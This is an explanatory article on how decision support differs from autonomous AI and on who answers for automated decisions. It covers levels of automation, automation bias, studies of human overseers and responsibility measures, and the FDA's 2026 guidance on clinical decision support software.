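# Decision support and autonomous AI: who answers for the final choice

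## How decision support differs from an autonomous system

A decision support system proposes a decision and leaves a person to judge it before anything happens. For example, it might list likely diagnoses for a doctor or suggest to a loan officer whether to lend. An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, makes choices that take effect without a person approving each one first. Both kinds of system can use the same prediction software, but whether a person has to approve the decision affects who answers for the result when it goes wrong.

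Decision support grew out of research on how organisations make decisions, carried out at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in the late 1950s and early 1960s. It became a research field of its own in the mid-1970s. In 1987 Texas Instruments completed a system that helped United Airlines assign aircraft to airport gates.

A decision passes through a decision support system in five steps. First, the system takes in data about a case, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history. A model, often a statistical formula fitted to past cases, then predicts something about this case, such as the chance that the applicant will default. Next, the system shows one or more candidate decisions, which can include rankings or scores and take effect only if a person adopts them. The user, such as a loan officer, doctor, judge or recruiter, reviews them and may override them by rejecting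 or changing them. The choice takes effect for the affected person, here the applicant, only after this review. An autonomous system goes from the prediction to the effect without waiting for the user.

### One loan application under three arrangements

Suppose that a self-employed electrician asks a bank for $15,000 to replace her van. Five years ago she went bankrupt over a hospital bill that her insurer refused to pay. The bank's model, which comes from an outside supplier, puts her chance of default at 12%, and the bank's limit is 10%. (The case and its figures are hypothetical.)

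If the system only recommends, the loan officer sees "decline" next to an applicant's file. He reads the file, notices that her bankruptcy came from a single medical bill, and approves the loan. If he had gone home early, her application would have waited until morning.

A lending system that acts unless stopped might place a refusal in the outgoing mail and give the loan officer an hour to withdraw it. If the officer doesn't open the applicant's file within that hour, perhaps because he went home early, the applicant gets the refusal.

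If the system acts alone, it sends the refusal within seconds. The officer may learn of it when she telephones to complain.

All three arrangements use the same data, model and limit. If the officer never disagreed with the system, each would produce the same letters. They differ only in the cases where he would have disagreed, and in what happens if he does not respond. Engineers describe them as having a human in the loop (a person approves each act), on the loop (a person monitors and can intervene) and out of the loop (a person does neither).

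### The ten levels of automation

The standard scale for these arrangements comes from underwater engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control submersible vehicles and their mechanical arms. A computer at the far end could do part of the work by itself, so the designer had to decide how much. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the same period, an operator could program an arm to unscrew a nut, start the routine with a button, and take back control at any time by pulling on the control stick.

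*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) presents the familiar form of the scale, which runs from the computer offering no help to the human having no part in the process.

| Level | What the system does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The whole decision and the whole action |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Choosing one |
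| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking it or finding another |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Stopping it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Undoing the act, where that is possible |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Asking, and undoing the act where possible |
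| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the system so determines | Responding to whatever it reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

Up to level 5, the system produces at most a candidate decision, and nothing happens until a person acts. At level 6 the system acts unless a person vetoes it in time, so it is already autonomous in the sense above, although a human remains on the loop while the veto lasts. From level 7 up, nobody can stop the act beforehand. A person who hears of it promptly may still be able to reverse it, as when a bank withdraws a refusal the next day, but some acts, such as a missile strike, are irreversible. The electrician's bank was at level 4 or 5 when its system recommended a decision, at level 6 when the officer had an hour to veto it, and somewhere from 7 to 10 when the system acted alone, depending on who was told.

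A single ladder of automation can't fully describe a system, because a decision has several parts and a designer can automate each to a different degree. Parasuraman and his colleagues therefore separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A bank may let software fetch credit files without asking anyone (high automation of the first function) but leave the choice entirely to its officer. Another option is for staff to type in every figure by hand while the software decides on the loans and sends the refusals. A useful account of how automated a loan desk is must therefore specify which function it refers to.

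### What the candidate decision leaves open

Even among systems that never act without approval, the user's share of the work varies a good deal with what appears on the screen.

Software that shows only a score does the analysis but leaves the most for a person to decide. A loan officer who sees a 12% risk score must still decide how much risk is too much, and whether something in the file makes the number wrong for this applicant. Once the bank adds its 10% limit and the screen shows "decline", whoever set the limit has already made most of that decision, possibly years earlier and for every applicant at once.

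A ranked list can give its user less choice than it appears to. A recruiter who receives the ten highest-ranked of 300 applications has a real choice among those ten, but she decides nothing about the other 290 unless she looks for them. For those 290 applicants, the ranking has much the same effect as a rejection by an autonomous system.

Two systems can both wait for approval and still leave the user very different amounts to decide. A system that gives a loan officer a single recommendation asks only for a yes or no. The officer has to think of any other option himself, such as a loan of $9,000 or the full sum with a guarantor, with the system's suggestion already on the screen. Researchers have proposed a formula for the user's share in such decisions.

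### Four kinds of responsibility

If the electrician loses her business over a wrong refusal, "Who was responsible?" can mean more than one thing. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of responsibility. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm from military teams of humans and AI, takes a question for each sense from the Edinburgh Declaration on responsible AI: what made this happen, whose duty was it to do something, who is liable, and who is answerable?

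Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. Porter and colleagues count a factor as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. It need not be the only cause or the main one. When the system only recommends, the officer's click is a cause, and so are the model's estimate, the bank's limit and the bankruptcy record. When the system acts alone, the officer is no longer a cause, but the other three factors still are.

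Role-responsibility means the tasks and duties that go with a position. The officer's job may include checking refusals, and Porter and colleagues offer tests of whether such a duty is reasonable to assign. The duty should be clearly worded, suit the context, be feasible in practice, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unrealistic duty is taking over an autonomous vehicle in an instant. The bank's one-hour veto could also be unrealistic. If the system queues 400 refusals for that hour, the officer has nine seconds to check each one.

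Legal liability is the duty to pay for harm or to undergo a penalty for it. It often falls on whoever caused the harm, and Porter and colleagues treat causation as a condition of liability. But *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, points out that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible for harm they contributed nothing to. The usual example is an employer who pays for an employee's negligence. The bank may therefore have to pay no matter who made the mistake, and a court can settle that without deciding whether the officer deserves blame.

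Moral responsibility, the last of these, covers both being the author of an act and being open to blame for it. A person with a good excuse may be the author of an act without being open to blame. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. It has no moral duties because it cannot choose to act differently, and no legal duties because no legal system treats it as a legal person. Companies can have such duties. On this view, a bank that lets its system act alone has not handed the system any moral or legal responsibility. Some person or institution still carries it, unless nobody can fairly be held responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

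Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. The person must have had enough control over the action, and must have known enough about what they were doing and what might follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes these conditions as each necessary and together sufficient. The same encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three because it divides control into a causal connection with the outcome and the freedom to act differently, but the substance is nearly the same.

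An officer who reads the file and has the power to approve meets both conditions, knowledge and control. If the screen shows only "decline", he keeps the control but loses much of the knowledge. If he has only nine seconds per file, he has little of either, though the bank's procedures may still describe him as the person who reviews refusals.

The mismatch between responsibility and control is older than machine learning. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs, created by automation, in which operators had very high responsibility and very little to do. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) similarly criticized designs that turn active controllers into passive monitors while society still holds them responsible for the results. A person blamed for a system they had little control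 over is now called a moral crumple zone.

### Automation bias

So far the officer has read the files whenever he had time, but in practice people who work with a generally reliable system tend to stop checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, and it produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong advice. For example, the officer refuses the electrician because the screen shows "decline", although her bank statements, open in the next window, show that she could easily repay. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system gave no advice. The officer might miss a forged payslip because the system raised no fraud warning and he has come to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that the file is sound.

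In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called this kind of overreliance "misuse" and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. The factors they list as affecting monitoring include the user's workload and the automation's reliability and consistency. An officer who has watched the system get 200 cases right has good reason to trust it on the next one, but that trust also makes the officer less likely to catch an error.

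Suppose a system is right on 95 of every 100 applications. An officer who accepts every recommendation is also right 95 times and changes no outcomes. A more careful officer catches three of the five errors and wrongly overturns one good recommendation, so she is right 97 times. She changes four outcomes, yet both officers put their names to all 100 decisions. A bank cannot tell from a high rate of agreement which kind of officer it employs, because someone who properly checks a good system will also agree with it nearly always. To find out, the bank would have to slip in some recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many the officer corrects.

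### Assistants, arbiters and managers

All of this assumes that the user has the final say whenever the procedure grants it. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) looked at what happens in actual workplaces. They interviewed 16 workers in the United States for about an hour and a half each and had them demonstrate the systems they used. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance, and five in management roles or under scheduling software. For each system, the researchers asked who issued the decision that counted, which they call authority, and who had to justify it, explain it or bear its consequences, which they call accountability. They sorted the answers into three roles for the AI.

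In the hospitals and clinics, the AI system assisted doctors by flagging anomalies on scans or suggesting diagnoses. The doctors made the decisions and answered for them. Overriding the system was an ordinary part of their job.

The scheduling, hiring and resource-allocation systems acted as managers, which in this study means that everyone had to follow their output or argue against it. A recruiting director described a system that officially only made recommendations. His team usually followed them, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the others. That system is at level 4 on the ten-level scale, the same as a diagnostic suggestion that a radiologist easily dismisses. The scale measures whether a person may override a system, but not how hard it is to do so. If the electrician's bank required a written memo and a superior's signature for every override, its system would still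 count as decision support, but its officers would probably override it less.

At the banks, the AI was an arbiter. Automated underwriting systems approved or denied loans, and staff told customers the result. Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position an "explainer-of-record". One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan, and he could not tell them why. The bankers wanted information they could give customers, such as what had led to the denial and what change might reverse it.

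Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority over those outcomes has moved to the system. They argue that scales of autonomy tend to miss this asymmetry. For instance, a 2025 scale for AI agents by Feng, McDonald and Zhang sorts systems by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer). Lee and colleagues object that someone classed as an approver or observer on such a scale may also have to defend or repair what the system did.

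Sixteen interviews cannot show how common any of this is, as the authors acknowledge. Each role also turned up mainly in one line of work, so the bankers' complaints might come from banking as much as from the arbiter arrangement. The researchers did not speak to customers or to the people who chose the systems. The interviews do establish that the position exists. Two of the bankers, both branch managers, described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster, and whom they thought the system had misjudged. The software gave the managers little means of recording the circumstances or changing the result, but they still had to explain the refusal to the customer.

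## A drone experiment and a formula for the user's share in a decision

The branch managers had to answer for refusals that they could hardly influence. A designer who removes bad options to stop users from choosing badly can put those users in a similar position. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting dilemma in *Don't blame me*. Organisations appoint a person to oversee an autonomous system partly to prevent harm and partly so that someone is responsible when harm occurs. Software that blocks dangerous options helps prevent harm, but it also weakens the link between the overseer's actions and the result, and it can turn the overseer into a scapegoat.

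### Overseeing a delivery drone

To see whether people feel this loss of responsibility, Faas and colleagues recruited 280 adults through Prolific, an online recruitment service for research, and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system left all six selectable for one group and greyed out all but four, two or one for the others. In the first nine rounds it never greyed out the correct action.

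In the tenth round, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" and with matching statements about the system and its developer.

Participants who had only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than those who had two, four or six. They also felt less that they had caused or understood it, which fits the two conditions philosophers usually set for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly.

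Accuracy over the first nine rounds followed the same pattern. The one-action group saved more drones and decided faster, as expected when the only available action is the correct one, but people with two actions did not do significantly better than people with six. The gain in safety and the loss of felt responsibility therefore both came when the number of actions dropped from two to one. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove ineffective options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. In this experiment, though, removing options while leaving a choice did not detectably improve safety.

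Nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash, yet participants with two or more actions accepted more responsibility for it than those with one. They seem to have responded to having a choice, whether or not it could have helped. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which let people choose without giving them real influence. Even the one-action group had a choice of this kind, because its members could reject the action and do nothing. Participants in all groups rarely did so. The paper gives the number of rejections as 50 in one place and 44 in another, out of about 2,800 decisions.

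It is unclear whether the one-action group shifted the blame to the AI. Ratings of the developer did not differ between groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI itself, but its results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

The participants were not drone operators, and nothing real was at stake. The main result comes from one question asked after a single unavoidable crash, and participants did not rate the company that would have deployed the drone. How much blame other people would assign is a separate question, which researchers have studied with mock jurors.

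Other studies report mixed findings on how responsible users feel. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) used a version of the dictator game, in which a participant decides how to divide money with someone who has no say. In their version, the participant made the decision jointly with either another person or a machine. The type of partner did not affect how responsible or guilty people felt. This result is compatible with that of the drone experiment, which varied the options rather than the partner. People may mind losing their choices more than sharing a decision with a machine.

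Feeling responsible may also do little to change what people do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of drivers. Respondents generally accepted responsibility when operating an automated vehicle, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

### The Responsibility Quantification model

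Since people can feel responsible for a crash they could not have prevented, their feelings are a poor measure of what they contributed. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, set out to calculate the contribution directly. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the user's share of causal responsibility as:

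share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken, such as approving or declining a loan, and Y is the system's recommendation. (In the general version, Y also includes the data the system collected and its analysis of them.) H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. It is the sum of each possibility's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows the recommendation.

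The share runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the action, and 1 if the action is independent of the recommendation.

Suppose that a bank's system recommends "approve" for half of all applications and "decline" for the other half, and that an officer overrides 10% of these recommendations at random. Approvals and refusals remain equally common, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can expect the officer to follow it with probability 0.9 and reverse it with probability 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. Dividing by 1 bit gives the officer a share of 0.47. The same calculation for other override rates gives these results:

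| Recommendations overridden at random | User's share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 4% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

The share isn't the percentage of decisions that the officer changes. It measures how hard his actions are to predict from the system's advice.

### What the formula counts as a contribution

An officer who tosses a coin for every application has a share of 1, because Douer and Meyer attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the human. That is defensible if the share is purely causal, since the coin-tosser determines who gets a loan. An officer who always does the opposite of what the system recommends has a share of 0, because his actions are perfectly predictable. That score is harder to defend, since he reverses every decision.

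The formula also does not distinguish good overrides from bad ones. The careful officer in the earlier example made four overrides, which raised the number of correct decisions from 95 to 97 out of 100. If the recommendations and her overrides are both split evenly between approvals and refusals, her share is about 0.24. A colleague who overrides four recommendations at random has the same share but gets about 91 decisions right on average.

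If the system makes no errors in some period, an officer who reads every file and agrees every time gets a share of 0, and so does an officer who never opens a file. The score is correct in the sense that neither officer changed any outcome. But the first would have caught a serious error if there had been one, which is presumably what the bank pays her to do. A high approval rate among people who supervise AI agents would also be ambiguous, because it wouldn't show whether they had checked the agents' work.

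Douer and Meyer compare their formula with an existing measure, the counterfactual pivotality model, which gives a very different answer for the loan officer. The model sets a person's responsibility for an outcome at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the person's action decisive. An officer with the final say is always decisive, so N is 0 and he is fully responsible for every loan, whether or not he read the file. Douer and Meyer consider the model of limited use for designing systems, because it applies to one known outcome at a time and leaves out probabilities. The results differ because the pivotality model measures the officer's power to change a decision, while Douer and Meyer's formula measures how far his decisions depart from the advice.

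Because the formula ignores time, it can also give the same share to a user who must approve each act and a user who can only veto it. Douer and Meyer take this to mean that the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop is sometimes smaller than people suppose. But their calculation assumes that the user always makes a choice. In the electrician's case, the two arrangements led to different results when the officer went home early.

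### Calculated, measured and felt shares

The formula can also predict a user's share before anyone uses a system. Douer and Meyer assume a perfectly rational user who knows how accurate the system is, has some independent information and weighs the two correctly. They describe accuracy by sensitivity, a standard measure of how well an observer can tell two kinds of thing apart. When the system's sensitivity is more than double the user's, the user's share drops below 20%, and when it is more than triple, the share is close to zero. A rational user should nearly always follow a much better system, even if the rules give the user the final say.

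*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested these predictions on 60 students, who played quality inspectors and had to reject defective items. The items were rectangles on a screen. Defective ones tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how a system had classified each item. The weaker of two systems was right 69% of the time and the stronger 87%. The experiment varied how hard the rectangles were to tell apart, so that participants judging by eye were about as accurate as one system or the other. They gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They did 100 trials with each system, and the first 50 were for practice.

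In a second experiment, 30 students got the harder rectangles and two strong systems. One system was overcautious, flagging nearly every defective item but also 65% of the good ones.

| Participant's own accuracy | System | Calculated share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| High | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Low | Strong but overcautious | 73% | 85% |

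The predictions were roughly right except where participants with low accuracy used the strong system. Their predicted contribution was 12%, but they contributed 46%, and 43% in the second experiment. These participants overrated their own ability and did worse than the system would have done alone. Their extra share was mostly mistakes. The formula counts these as contributions, the same weakness that appeared in the example of the officer who overrides at random. The participants relied on the system too little, the reverse of automation bias, perhaps because they had immediate feedback and no other work to do.

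A user can matter even when the system is much better than the user at telling good items from bad. Only about half the items the overcautious system flagged were defective, so participants had to decide for themselves what to do about a red light. A similar situation would arise in a bank if the system's supplier was very worried about defaults and the loan officer wanted to make loans.

Douer and Meyer also asked participants how much they had contributed. The average answers closely tracked the measured shares, with a correlation of 0.94, though this compares only six group averages. Most of the questions were about whether the participant had relied on the system, which isn't quite the same as asking about responsibility. Participants with low accuracy rated their own contribution with the strong system at 2.5 out of 7, but gave an average of 4.3 to the statement that a human aided by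 this system "remains responsible for the classification process". The two scores may not be directly comparable, but people can evidently think that the system contributed most and still hold a person responsible.

### Blame in a cheese factory

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the formula to a dairy in Israel. When a sensor shows that one of the dairy's 30 milk containers is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month a faulty sensor shows a full container as empty, and if the operator flushes it, the milk is ruined.

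The operator can leave the control room, climb a ladder and look, but this holds up production for 15 minutes and costs about 750 shekels. Flushing a container that still has milk in it costs about 5,040 shekels. False alerts are so rare that even when the operator believes there is milk in the container, the alert is still 99.8% likely to be correct. The expected cost of flushing is then about 11 shekels, far less than looking would cost. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, and the operator's calculated share in the decision is zero.

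The researchers described three incidents to five employees and asked how responsible the operator was in each. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alert during a busy shift and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought he bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, quality manager, chief financial officer and production worker all held him fully responsible. In another incident, the operator suspected a false alert, went to check and found that the container was in fact empty. Most respondents thought he had acted correctly, but three of the five still considered him responsible for the delay.

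The shift supervisor argued that in the first incident the operator should have called the supervisor, who had filled that container half an hour earlier. The calculation leaves out this option. But 30 containers produce about 144 alerts a day, so calling about each one would mean nearly 4,000 calls a month to save a single container of milk. A display showing when each container was last filled would be more practical. It would also give the operator some independent information and possibly a share in the decision above zero.

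Douer and colleagues call the five employees' answers anecdotal. They say their earlier laboratory study also found that people tend to hold others more responsible than themselves, but the current version of that study reports that participants rated themselves and others similarly. The dairy case is evidence that an operator can be blamed for following the best available policy, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens.

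### Judging a single past decision

An average share is of little use to an investigator examining one refused loan. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, start from a single case. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. Its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer propose two measures for judging a single decision of this kind.

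The first concerns the information behind the decision and compares what a rational user would believe from the system's evidence alone, from the user's own evidence alone, and from both together. The user's share is 0 if the user's own evidence added nothing and 1 if the system's evidence added nothing. If each source on its own would have led to the same belief, the share is 0.5. This largely answers the objection about the officer who checks a file and agrees. She gets 0.5 if she reaches the system's estimate independently, while an officer who never opened the file gets 0.

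The second measure rates how reasonable the choice was, given everything the user knew. The action with the highest expected benefit scores 1 and worse actions score less, so overriding good advice at random now scores badly. But the score depends on the units the investigator chooses for costs and benefits. By Douer and Meyer's formula, an action 2 units worse than the best one scores about 0.14. With units ten times as large, the same gap becomes 0.2 and the score rises to 0.82.

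*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead builds a causal model of the whole decision. It compares the expected loss from what was done with that from the alternatives, and assigns blame to each party according to what that party could have known. All these measures for single decisions need information that organisations may not keep. A bank's records might show that an officer clicked "decline" on the electrician's application, but not whether he had opened her file or what he would have thought of it without the system's advice.

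## The American rule for software that advises doctors

US law judges medical software by its purpose, not by how a particular doctor uses it, so it doesn't need records of how doctors reached each decision. Software that only gives doctors advice they can check for themselves isn't a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review it. Software that fails this test is a device, and its supplier may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it.

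Congress set this rule in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In effect, the doctor's review of each recommendation replaces the FDA's review of the software. This protects patients only if doctors can catch the software's mistakes.

### The four criteria

The text of section 520(o)(1)(E), which the federal government publishes on govinfo, contains four criteria. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all of them:

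1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a system such as heart-monitoring electrodes.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
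4. Its purpose is also to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the criteria. The agency issued this guidance on 29 January to make a minor correction to the version of 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022. The guidance is not legally binding, but suppliers can see from it which software the agency plans to regulate.

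The first two criteria concern the kind of data the software uses. A doctor's written description of an abnormal heart rhythm is medical information, but the electrical trace that the doctor read is a pattern. Similarly, one blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The doctor's part in the decision matters only for the third and fourth criteria, so a program that examines a medical image and returns a ranked list of possible diagnoses is a device even if a radiologist makes the final choice.

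### Advice that does not direct the doctor

Under the third criterion, the FDA lets software inform or influence a professional's judgment but not replace or direct it. A list of options qualifies, whether or not the software ranks them. One of the agency's examples is a program that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and returns a ranked list of treatments. Warnings about harmful drug interactions also qualify.

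Software fails the third criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction. On the ten-level scale of automation, the FDA therefore accepts level 3, where the system narrows the options to a few, and objects to level 4, where it suggests one. A doctor can reject the system's advice as freely at level 4 as at level 3. The statute refers to "recommendations" without setting a minimum number of options.

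### Advice that the doctor can check

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that suppliers tell the doctor what the software is for, which patients it suits and what data it needs. Suppliers should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, including the data they used and the results of any clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant details and point out problems such as missing data.

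Two of the FDA's examples show that this information can determine whether a program is a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and give the doctor a ranked list of approved treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program isn't a device because it identifies the studies that best match the patient, gives the doctor the full reports and summarises how strong each study is. The depression program is a device because it provides neither the full reports nor the best-matching studies, although its list gives the doctor just as many options.

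The FDA describes another program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Despite its large training set, the program is a device because the doctor can't see which information it took from the patient's record or which variables most influenced its advice. The supplier also gives too little detail about the training and test data for the doctor to judge whether the results apply to her own patients.

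These two criteria roughly match the conditions philosophers usually set for moral responsibility. The third leaves the doctor in control of the decision, and the fourth gives her the knowledge to make it.

It is harder to settle how much a doctor needs to know. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), a commentary on an FDA law blog, describes the disclosures that the 2022 version seemed to require as virtually impossible to provide. The 2026 version accepts a summary of the general approach and advises suppliers not to overload the doctor with information. A busy doctor is more likely to read a short explanation, but it may leave out the detail that would have revealed a mistake.

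### Why urgent decisions fail the test

The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test result related to heart function to predict her risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack. If the program used the same information to predict an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device.

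With the first prediction, the doctor can read the studies behind the score, repeat the blood test and ask the patient to come back next week. With the second, she may have to decide before the appointment ends whether to send the patient to hospital. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. For the same reason, a program that analyses patient records for signs of sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is a device.

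The FDA also gives automation bias as a reason. It argues that the bias increases in urgent situations because the user can't properly consider other information.

The agency cites thin evidence for this. The law firm Cooley points out in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA relies on a single aeronautics paper from 2004, and that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work. People also sometimes rely too little on automated advice, as the students who sorted rectangles in Douer and Meyer's experiment did with the stronger system. But the FDA's conclusion doesn't depend on automation bias, because a doctor who has no time to look at the basis of a recommendation can't review it independently.

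If software for urgent decisions fails the test, the FDA can examine it before sale, but it is not banned. This review is most useful where the doctor has the least time to examine the software's advice.

The FDA has not said how soon a predicted event must be for the prediction to count as time-critical. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the cardiovascular example leaves the cut-off unclear. In another example, the FDA permits 90-day and one-year predictions of death after a lung transplant, provided that they support planning before the operation. But it counts a program that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from daily measurements as time-critical, without mentioning any period. These examples give no clear answer for software that predicts heart attacks over the next two weeks.

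### When the software offers only one option

In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave the user a single output instead of a list of options. Under the 2026 guidance, a specific output still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA will use "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules.

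The agency illustrates the policy with pairs of similar programs:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates as a device | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Type of data |
| Drafts a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image to produce the findings | Type of data |
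| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Estimates the risk of death in the months after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | Urgency |

Single-recommendation software still fails the third criterion, and the FDA is only choosing not to regulate it, as Gonzalez and Newberger explain. Cooley goes further than the FDA's own text by saying such software can now count as a non-device. The difference matters if the FDA changes its mind. To bring properly exempt software back under the device rules, the government must find that its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for public comment. Because single-recommendation software is still a device, the FDA can withdraw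 its enforcement discretion without making such a finding.

The main argument for the change is that the old rule encouraged pointless options. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, a common criticism was that developers had to build "artificial choice" into their tools even where clinical guidelines supported one best option. Listing two extra treatments that a doctor would never prescribe doesn't help her, and she might pick one by mistake.

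According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute.

The objection is that a doctor who is given only one option has less to judge. Like the loan officer who sees a single recommendation, she has to think of any alternatives herself. The drone experiment can't show how much this matters when the recommendation is wrong, because the only action it left available was correct in every round that measured accuracy.

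The exception also depends on a medical judgment that the supplier makes before the doctor sees anything. To decide whether its software needs FDA review, the supplier must first decide whether only one option is appropriate. The agency gives suppliers little help because it does not define "clinically appropriate", as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Its examples are also generous. The back-pain program may choose between conservative treatment and referral to a surgeon, even though two competent doctors could well disagree about that choice for the same patient.

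Still, the number of options is a poor measure of how much the doctor decides. A single antibiotic recommendation with clear reasons and a note that the patient's allergy record is missing may help her decide more than five names without explanation. A risk score also leaves most of the decision to the doctor, but the 2022 guidance treated a score for a specific disease as a specific output. Such a score therefore failed the third criterion, while a ranked list of treatments could pass. The 2026 guidance removes the statement about risk scores and includes several of them among the software that the FDA will leave alone.

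Gonzalez and Newberger welcome some loosening of the rules for low-risk software, but they question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They are particularly concerned about risk scores and likely diagnoses from inadequately validated software. They also find it unusual that the agency made changes of this size without asking for public comment.

### Intended use and actual use

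All four criteria concern what the software is intended to do. The FDA can look for that intention in a supplier's labelling and marketing as well as in how the software works, so a supplier that advertises its program as a replacement for a doctor's judgment would probably lose the exemption. But a program that gives doctors all the information they need to check its advice can qualify even if most of them accept the advice without reading that information. The FDA says only that developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation. In the statute's procedure for bringing exempt software back under the device rules, the FDA likewise considers whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the advice, not how often they accept it. Finding out what doctors do in practice takes experiments, such as those with radiologists.

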